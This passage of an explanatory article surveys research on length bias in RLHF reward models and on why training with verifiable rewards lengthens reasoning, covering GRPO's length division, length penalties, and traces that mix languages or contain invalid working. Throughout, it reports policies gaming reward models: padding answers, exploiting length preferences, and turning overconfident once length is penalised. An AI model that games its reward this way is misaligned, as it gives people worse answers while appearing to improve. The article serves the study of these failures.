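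Training the policy then amplifies the preference for longer answers. If a reward model has learned only that the longer of two answers wins 55.7% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that it scores the longer answer 0.23 points higher. But Singhal and colleagues set β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, to 0.04, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.23/0.04), or about 300. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the optimal policy would almost always write the longer one.

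The problem persists with newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a rescaled reward, the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while the average length barely changed, at 1,178 tokens.

### How much of the improvement was length?

Singhal and colleagues used three datasets whose preferences came from different sources. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from technical forums, ranked by readers' upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair and was instructed to make one of them unhelpful. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then a policy with PPO, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama.

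| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The average reward can rise because answers of each length get better, or because the policy writes more of the long answers that already scored well. Suppose short answers average a reward of 0 and long ones average 1. A policy that goes from 50% long answers to 90% raises its average from 0.5 to 0.9, although neither kind has improved. To separate the two effects, researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the overall reward rose by 0.82,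 but the rise within groups averaged only 0.02.

The 2% figure is fragile, because the WebGPT policy's answers had become so long that few groups contained answers from both before and after training. The share was 15% in a run with three times the KL penalty, which kept the average answer length at 120 tokens. The 53% on Stack may also make the reward model look better than it is, because the starting model's answers there were already close to the maximum length, which left less to gain from writing more.

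The team then discarded the learned reward model altogether and trained on a reward for length alone:

$$R^{*}(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|.$$

Here len(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target length, which was 156 for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens both get 0.5. Policies trained with this reward beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on human or simulated preferences did.

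The judges in these comparisons were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, and they may have favoured length themselves, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%. Without the KL penalty, that policy's answers grew to 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents easy ways of filling space, such as repetition, and so pushes the policy towards more descriptive answers. Either way, a good win rate against the starting model is weak evidence that a reward model has learned much beyond length.

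They also tried to limit answer length during policy training. Raising the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards or leaving overlong answers out of the updates cut the average answer on WebGPT to between 120 and 128 tokens, but also lowered the reward somewhat. Penalising length directly worked less well, and on two of the three datasets the reward stopped rising. In every run that worked, answers were still longer than the starting model's. They concluded that the reward model was the main cause.

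### Balancing the data

An obvious remedy is to balance the comparisons by length. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer lost as often as it won. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is worse than always picking the longer answer.

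The results on the other datasets were inconsistent. On RLCD, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. Even so, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary RLHF policy.

A reward model that ignores length inevitably loses some accuracy, because the longer answer also wins more often in the test data. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that it also loses something of value. They repeated the balancing experiment on WebGPT with a different base model, Vicuna-7B, and counted errors separately for comparisons in which people had chosen the longer answer.

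| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Errors elsewhere | Policy's mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | 125 |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | 228 |

The last row is their own method. Like the early correction in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), it trains one component to judge quality and another to capture length. It then adds a weight that depends on the prompt:

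$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+w(x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

Training pushes the quality score q to be uncorrelated with answer length and the length score ℓ to follow length closely. The weight w(x) can then be large for a request to explain something to a five-year-old, where people may want a fuller answer, and small for a question about why garlic is spicy. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting policy beat the policy trained on the uncorrected reward model in 37% of comparisons, lost 28% and tied the rest. The policy trained on balanced data won 25% and lost 45%. A judge that favours longer answers could explain the second result but not the first, where the winning answers were shorter on average.

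Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, interpret the same pattern of errors differently. They fit a curve to reward as a function of length, which rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, and train the reward model so that its rewards are uncorrelated with that curve. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% where people had preferred the longer answer and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where they had preferred the shorter one, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues see the fall as the loss of a shortcut, since a rule that always chose the longer answer would score 100% on the first group.

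People may choose a longer answer because they want the detail or because the length itself sways them. The preference data fit both explanations, since they record only which answer someone chose.

### Same content, more words

One way to separate the effect of length from that of content is to change an answer's length while keeping its content fixed. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) define length bias by how the reward would change if the same content were expressed more concisely. If a longer answer no longer beats its rival once its padding is removed, the original preference was due to length rather than better content. To correct the bias, they train the reward model on artificial pairs of answers, some with the same meaning but different lengths and others with similar lengths but different content.

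*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used rewritten answers to compare reward models' preferences with people's. When an answer was padded to make it longer, four reward models trained on the Skywork collection of preference data chose the padded version about 60% of the time. Similar tests covered lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across all five features, exaggerating a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, so people slightly disliked it, and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Further training on pairs in which the padded answer always lost reduced disagreement with the human majority on length by only 3.4 percentage points.

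Newer reward models can make the opposite mistake and favour shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had a language model pad the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

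| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after the team's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

When the solutions were about equally long, the older model did no better than a coin. Its 83.7% on padded solutions came from preferring length, which in this test happened to coincide with being right. All four newer models could tell right from wrong, but they became less accurate when the right solution was padded, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this introduced a bias in the other direction. (Some of the drop could also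 come from mistakes in the padded solutions, which a fairly small model wrote.)

These models don't prefer short answers in general. On RewardBench2, a broad benchmark for reward models, length and reward were still positively correlated for Skywork-Llama-8B, at 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. A reward model can reasonably mark down a 477-word solution to a simple sum, but it shouldn't do so by so much that a wrong answer scores higher. Fein and colleagues accordingly say that their target is a ranking in which verbosity alone never puts an incorrect answer first, rather than "global length neutrality".

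They correct the bias inside the reward model. They average its internal state over padded solutions and over concise ones, and take the difference as the direction that represents padding. They then remove that component from the internal state of every new answer before the model computes a score. This restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the newer models and brought DeBERTa back to roughly chance accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

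### Why the choice of correlation matters

Many corrections aim for zero correlation between length and reward, but that correlation depends on which answers are used to calculate it. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how a reward model's scores rise with length and subtracts the trend, without retraining the model. This raised performance on the original RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models.

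*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the method on five reward models. Across all answers pooled, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models now had a negative correlation, and for three of them it was larger in size than before the correction.

The pooled figure mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. A request for an essay gets longer answers than a question that asks for a date, and those answers may also score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to length. Since GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, a correction can pass the pooled test and still push the policy towards answers that are too short.

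### When people want the longer answer

A deeper objection is that people may simply like detail, in which case a reward model that ignores length is less accurate about what they want. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) supports this with an analysis of about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models. When accuracy, formatting and tone were held constant statistically, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. An answer with a perfect accuracy score beat one that scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time.

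The preference for longer answers also varied by prompt and by user. The longer answer's win rate rose to 66% on some kinds of prompt, and an estimated 9% of users preferred shorter answers. Applying the same length correction to everyone would be wrong for many users.

People may not be aware of how much length affects their ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants rated answers and reported what they valued. Length, which the survey did not cover, was the feature most strongly associated with their ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with ratings 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings.

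These results show that people choose longer answers, but not that longer answers help them. The accuracy scores in the Arena study came from a language model and didn't measure completeness directly, so some of the apparent effect of length may be due to useful content. However, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for patient safety.

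Length and quality are hard to separate even in an experiment. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one 99.3% of the time, and people chose it in 66.9% of cases. The researchers later generated new outputs to reverse which one was longer, but they caution that rewriting an answer to a set length may also change its quality.

Shortening answers can also remove information that the user needs. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models given a stored note that the user likes short answers. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. It cut optional items more heavily, from 45% to 23%. DeepSeek V4 Pro shortened its answers to 152 words and still included 89% of the critical items, down from 96%.

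### What a correction should aim for

If useful content takes words, even a reward model that measured content perfectly would give longer answers somewhat higher scores on average. Zhao and colleagues' method pushes the correlation between length and reward towards zero, but they concede that the true value may not be zero. A better aim is for useful additions to raise the score and padding not to, and for neither to lift a wrong answer above a right one.

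Language models that act as judges can already meet part of this standard. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired complete answers with truncated versions, and all five judges it tested chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. When answers were padded with filler, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised the filler, while others favoured the longer version. A test with only truncated pairs would miss this difference, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would get every pair right.

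Even a reward model that passes both tests can reward the wrong behaviour, because training may exploit some other feature once longer answers stop raising the reward. Lamparth and colleagues showed this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the learned reward for every 100 tokens. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The runs without a penalty showed no such changes.

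A likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up tokens, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. The penalties were also heavy. At the highest setting, 50 extra tokens lowered the reward by 4 points. With a gap that large, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would prefer the shorter answer 98% of the time. A gentler penalty might do less damage.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such biases reported enough to rule out that the correction had replaced one bias with another, and none measured the trained policy's confidence.

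## Why does training on verifiable rewards lengthen reasoning?

Learned reward models score long answers higher partly because human raters preferred them. A check on the final answer doesn't measure length, yet models trained on such checks often write far more than they did before training.

Training on verifiable rewards lengthens reasoning for two main reasons. Longer reasoning can solve problems that shorter reasoning can't, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards length. Some training algorithms also unintentionally favour long responses because of how they average over tokens. Average length rises in much the same way in both cases, but only the first kind of growth improves accuracy.

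### Growth that solves problems

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its responses grew steadily longer. The reward was the sum of an accuracy check and a check that the model had put its reasoning and its answer between the right tags, and neither check rewarded length.

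The gains were largest on hard problems. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%.

The best evidence that length itself helped comes from step 8,200, when DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and length jumped. *DLER* (2025) counts such a limit among length penalties, because a response that exceeds it receives no reward. Before the change, a solution that needed 40,000 tokens would have been cut off before stating its answer. Afterwards, it could receive the full reward. This is a single training run, but the change in the limit makes it hard to dismiss the extra length as padding.

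Some of the extra text was self-checking. DeepSeek-AI counted ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their number rose five- to sevenfold, though longer responses would contain more of them in any case. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after about step 8,000. But self-checking predates this training, since Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found "wait" and "aha" in answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started. They also found that more self-reflection in R1-Zero's responses did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

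Verifiable rewards don't always lengthen responses. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), every trained model averaged between 433 and 557 tokens on the 500 MATH problems, close to the starting model's 466. On open-ended requests, the models trained with a checker wrote about 437 tokens, down from 668 before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses under plain GRPO shrank almost to nothing as the policy learned to answer without writing out any reasoning.

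Reasoning length seems to move toward that of the responses that receive higher rewards. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested rewards based on log-probabilities instead of on checking the answer. At first, longer reasoning was associated with lower reward, and the reasoning got shorter. Its length later recovered on problems with checkable answers, but on other tasks it fell to about 10 tokens and stayed there.

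### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

In the basic policy update, the advantage multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability, which is a sum over tokens, so every token should get the full advantage. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeekMath* instead averages over each response's tokens before it averages over the group. Without clipping and the KL penalty, its update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} g_{i,t}.$$

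Here n_i is the number of tokens in response i, and g_{i,t} is the gradient of the log-probability of its t-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing by n_i is equivalent to dividing the advantage by n_i.

Suppose a group contains two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and two correct answers of the same lengths. Each wrong answer has an advantage of −1, and each correct answer has an advantage of +1.

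| Response | Weight on each token, GRPO | Weight on each token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.5 |
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.5 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.5 |

GRPO penalizes the long wrong answer only a tenth as much as the short one. Over many updates, short wrong answers lose probability faster, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among correct answers, GRPO reinforces the short one ten times as strongly. The bias should therefore widen the gap in length, making wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter. This alone doesn't imply that average length will rise, since the two effects cancel in this example.

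The right-hand column shows the correction that Liu, Chen and colleagues propose, called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). It removes the division by length and also the division by the standard deviation, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} g_{i,t}.$$

In code, developers can still divide by a constant, such as the maximum response length, because that only changes the step size. The standard deviation is dropped because dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that nearly every response gets right or wrong. In a group of sixteen responses, this division multiplies the advantages by about 4 when one response is correct and by 2 when eight are.

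To test the correction, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with the corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Responses got longer under both while the reward was rising, so the bias did not cause all of the growth. Once the reward levelled off, only GRPO's responses kept getting longer. On the test problems, the two models were similarly accurate, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter.

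Some PPO code has the same problem as GRPO. PPO's published formula doesn't divide by response length, but all five open-source implementations the team examined do. The team suspects the division came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) that responses grow mainly because training gives every token equal credit and then scales that credit by length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve Countdown puzzles, which ask for a way to combine a few numbers to reach a target. When the model learned only from its correct answers, its responses stayed roughly the same length. Under GRPO, and under a simpler method that also learned from wrong answers, the wrong answers became much longer and the correct ones only slightly longer.

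As a model improves, its remaining mistakes come from harder puzzles, which might explain some of that length. But the version trained only on correct answers also improved, without the same growth. The experiment supports the idea that training on wrong answers makes them longer. It is weaker evidence that equal credit is the cause, because Dr. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same credit. Results from a short puzzle are also weak evidence about problems that take tens of thousands of tokens.

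According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, reduces bias but makes gradients noisier. *VL Norm* (2025) traces much of the noise to long responses. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) compares GRPO's rule with one that gives every token in the group equal weight. Under equal weighting, if wrong answers average 1,000 tokens and correct ones 100, the wrong answers get ten times the total weight. The exact gradient also has this imbalance, but the imbalance can make single updates lopsided.

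The experiments trained two small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. Weighting tokens equally gave higher peak accuracy than GRPO's rule in three of the four comparisons, but by the last training step GRPO's rule was ahead in three of the four. No gap was larger than 2.7 percentage points, so the choice between these rules seems to matter more for length and stability than for accuracy.

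### How much of R1-Zero's growth does the bias explain?

Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the bias may have contributed to R1-Zero's growth. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1*, however, contains no division by length. Without the KL penalty, it is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\!\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

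Here ρ_i is the ratio of the whole response's new probability to its probability when the policy sampled it. At the first step of an update, the gradient of ρ_i equals the gradient of the response's log-probability. Every token then gets the full advantage, so the loss doesn't favor long wrong answers.

But the printed formula may be shorthand. DeepSeek-AI cites *DeepSeekMath* for the algorithm, and the formula there includes the division. The company also describes clipping as cutting off the gradient for individual tokens, which fits a loss computed token by token better than it fits the printed formula. The code may also contain a division that the formula lacks, as in the PPO implementations.

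Even if the code did include the division, the bias is unlikely to be the main explanation. It doesn't explain the rise in accuracy or the jump in length when the limit doubled. Among correct answers it favours shorter ones, and correct answers made up a growing share of R1-Zero's output. Some of the growth in length may still have been waste. DeepSeek-AI's length curve averages over all training responses, so it doesn't show whether wrong answers grew faster than correct ones, and the company admits that the finished R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions.

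Switching to GRPO may have allowed longer responses because it handles the KL penalty differently. In PPO, developers usually subtract the penalty from the reward at every token, so a response twice as long incurs roughly twice the total penalty. GRPO puts the penalty in a separate term of the loss. DeepSeek-AI suggests that PPO's version may discourage long responses.

### When the same division shortens responses

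Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) is a close relative of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. It replaces the token ratios with one number per response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/n_i}.$$

GSPO can shorten responses, even though its exponent brings the division by length back into the gradient and might be expected to lengthen them. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which works with images as well as text, and changed only the loss function. Response length grew under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO.

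They attribute the difference to which answers remain after clipping. In GRPO, the contributions from correct and wrong answers roughly balance, so the bias has little overall effect on length. GSPO clips far more tokens, and developers commonly set a looser limit for responses that are gaining probability than for those losing it. In these runs, the limits on the probability ratio were 0.0025 above 1 and 0.002 below it. Clipping therefore removes more wrong answers than correct ones from the update. Correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

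LUSPO multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. Models trained with LUSPO wrote longer responses and scored higher than those trained with GSPO.

| Model | Algorithm | Mean length, tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
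| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's gains amount to less than one problem per set. The larger model's 17-point gain on AIME 2025 is harder to attribute to chance.

The training problems also affected response length. When the team added competition mathematics to the image model's training data, its responses grew longer even under GSPO. Those problems need more reasoning, so longer responses earned more reward, and this incentive evidently outweighed the bias in the loss.

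### Penalties on length

Developers who want shorter reasoning can change the reward as well as the loss. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this. One penalty, RLOO-LP, reduces the reward for a correct answer according to how its length compares with that of other correct answers to the same prompt:

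$$r(x,y)=\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)-m(x)}{d(x)}\right)\right).$$

Here, m(x) and d(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, σ is the same sigmoid function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.5, a correct answer earns 0.75 if its length is average, 0.63 if it is one standard deviation longer, and 0.87 if it is one standard deviation shorter. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so shortening it doesn't raise the reward.

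The adaptive length penalty (ALP) charges more on problems that the policy already solves:

$$r(x,y)=\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}-\beta\,\mathrm{len}(y)\,\max\!\left(\mathrm{acc}(x),\tfrac{1}{G}\right).$$

Here acc(x) is the share of the group's G responses that are correct, and β is the strength of this penalty, unrelated to the KL penalty's β. With β = 0.00001, a group of 16 and a response of 10,000 tokens, the deduction is 0.1 if all 16 responses are correct and about 0.006 if only one is. As written, the formula also penalizes wrong answers for their length.

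Combining a length penalty with GRPO can discourage correct responses that are long. *DRPO* (2025) gives the example of six responses, three of them correct, whose rewards after the penalty are 0.73, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. The third response is correct but long, and its advantage would be +1 without the penalty. The penalty lowers its reward below the group's average, which makes its advantage about −0.2, so training makes the response less likely. The paper's method avoids this by comparing lengths only among correct responses, so each one keeps a positive signal.

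*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) reports that heavy penalties often make responses very short or cause training to collapse.

A well-chosen length incentive can nevertheless improve accuracy. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, scored 52.4% on one benchmark, averaging 13,213 tokens per response. Plain GRPO raised the score to 57.1% and cut the average length to 11,079 tokens, because the model already wrote long responses. GRPO with rewards rescaled by length reached 60.1% with 7,923 tokens. On an easier benchmark, plain GRPO lengthened responses from 6,385 to 7,256 tokens and gained half a point, while the rescaled version gained about three points with 3,090 tokens.

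### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

To find out how accuracy depends on length, Nohara and colleagues trained many policies from three starting models of between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, varying the strength of the penalty. They used four mathematics benchmarks and, for one of the models, repeated the experiment on two programming benchmarks. Each trained policy gives one point on a graph of accuracy against average length.

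In many of these graphs, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME problems. The best policy trained with ALP reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the policy trained without a penalty reached 19.5% with over 12,000. The penalised policy therefore Pareto-dominates the other on correctness and brevity, which conflict only at lengths below the peak.

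The size of this gap should be treated with some caution, because it is about one and a half problems out of 30 and the 24.7% is the best of several settings. The general pattern is better supported, because it appeared with three different ways of controlling length and in both mathematics and programming. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the pattern remained when the team gave every run the same computing time. It also remained when they raised the limit on test responses from 32,000 tokens to 64,000, so long responses weren't failing merely because they hit the limit.

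Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, since the policy trained without a penalty did as well as the best penalised one, or slightly better. The 2025 AIME problems, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, were another. Accuracy on them kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger, and the team thinks that even the policies with the longest outputs may not have reached peak accuracy. The best length therefore depends on the problems as well as the model.

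The team also tried GFPO, a method that samples 16 responses and trains only on the 8 shortest. Responses grew longer, whereas the published results had shown them getting shorter. The team suspects this happened because GFPO leaves out the longest responses and so never penalises long mistakes.

### Why the most frequent answer kept improving

A model can give different answers to the same question when its responses are sampled. Nohara and colleagues drew 64 responses to each AIME problem and grouped them by final answer. Ordinary accuracy is the average share of responses that are correct. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the most frequent answer is correct. When responses were long, ordinary accuracy levelled off or fell in many cases while mode accuracy kept rising.

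An invented example with three problems and ten responses to each shows how this can happen.

| | Shorter policy | Longer policy |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, correct responses | 9 | 7 |
| Problem 2, correct responses | 9 | 7 |
| Problem 3, correct responses | 3 (five others agree on one wrong answer) | 5 (the others all differ) |
| Ordinary accuracy | 70% | 63% |
| Mode accuracy | 67% | 100% |
| Responses outside the most frequent answer | 23% | 37% |

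The longer policy has found the right answer to the third problem, where the shorter one usually repeats the same mistake, and it gains two correct responses there. On the first two problems it is still mostly right, but it errs more often than the shorter policy and loses four correct responses.

The last row of the table is what the team calls mode leakage. With p_q for the share of responses to problem q that give the most frequent answer, and Q for the set of problems, it is

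$$\text{mode leakage}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}(1-p_q).$$

For Qwen3-4B-Base on the 500 MATH problems, leakage rose steadily with length. For the other two models, it was lowest near the length with the best ordinary accuracy and higher on either side. With very short reasoning, the models often failed to settle on any answer. With very long reasoning, their most likely answer was more often correct, but individual attempts strayed from it. The measurements don't show why, but each additional step may give the model another chance to make a mistake or abandon a correct result.

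The best length therefore also depends on how people use the model. A policy near the peak is better for someone who reads a single answer, but a system that samples many responses and takes the most common answer may do better with a policy that writes longer responses. When DeepSeek-AI took a majority vote over 16 responses, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 77.9% to 86.7%, using sixteen times the compute needed to generate one response.

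## What does each kind of reward do to clarity?

A long response can be easy to follow and a short one baffling, so length is a poor guide to clarity. Clarity also depends on who is reading. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe reads only the final answer, while a developer trying to find out why a coding model deleted a file reads the reasoning trace. Researchers use words like "readability" and "legibility" for at least three different qualities:

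| Quality | Can a preference-trained reward model measure it? | Can a check of the final answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer reads well | Yes, since raters read the answers they compare | No |
| A person can follow the reasoning trace | Only if raters saw the trace | No |
| A weaker reader can check the reasoning | Only so far as raters prefer reasoning they can check | No |

A weaker reader here is one who could not reliably solve the problem alone, such as a small model or a person in a hurry. A response can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a tidy answer may follow an unreadable trace, and a trace in plain English may leave out the step that contains the mistake.

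A reward model learns from whatever its raters compared. For R1, DeepSeek-AI had its helpfulness reward model score only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Its safety reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning trace, but for safety rather than clarity. Showing raters the trace would only partly help, because they would report which response they preferred, and they may prefer a confident, well-laid-out mistake.

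A correctness check looks only at the final answer, so a correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether the working is clear, muddled or contains two errors that cancel out. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct answers come with invalid working. They trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in the training data, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid working. In more than half of those cases, the syntax and arithmetic were correct but the model used the wrong quantities.

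Models trained on lightly scrambled traces answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for those trained on clean traces, yet none of their own traces passed the check. This shows that a trace can help the model that writes it even if it is useless as a proof. The experiment can't show what RLVR does to traces, because these models learned from examples, without reinforcement learning.

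### Two languages in one trace

The best-known case of a model losing clarity under verifiable rewards is R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero's reasoning traces as hard to read and says that some mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages in its base model's training data. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models mix languages more on harder tasks but still tend to give the final answer in the user's language.

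In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave models from two families a Chinese version of the 500 MATH problems to find out which stage of training causes language mixing. They ignored formulas, which look the same in both languages.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
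|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Examples and RLHF | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Includes RLVR and a language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

RLHF and training on examples were associated with less language mixing, probably because people write and prefer answers in one language. RLVR was associated with more mixing. These models hardly mixed languages when prompted in English.

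Li and colleagues also tracked one model through RLVR training. Language mixing increased as training went on, and among responses to the same prompt, the mixed ones tended to have higher advantages, so GRPO reinforced them. A check that ignores language can therefore still increase mixing if mixed traces reach the right answer more often. They might do so partly because some terms are more convenient in one language. The English word "undefined" is a single token with a precise mathematical meaning, while each of the two usual Chinese equivalents takes two tokens and is more ambiguous.

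DeepSeek-AI's remedy was to pay for consistency. While training R1, it added this term to the reward:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}.$$

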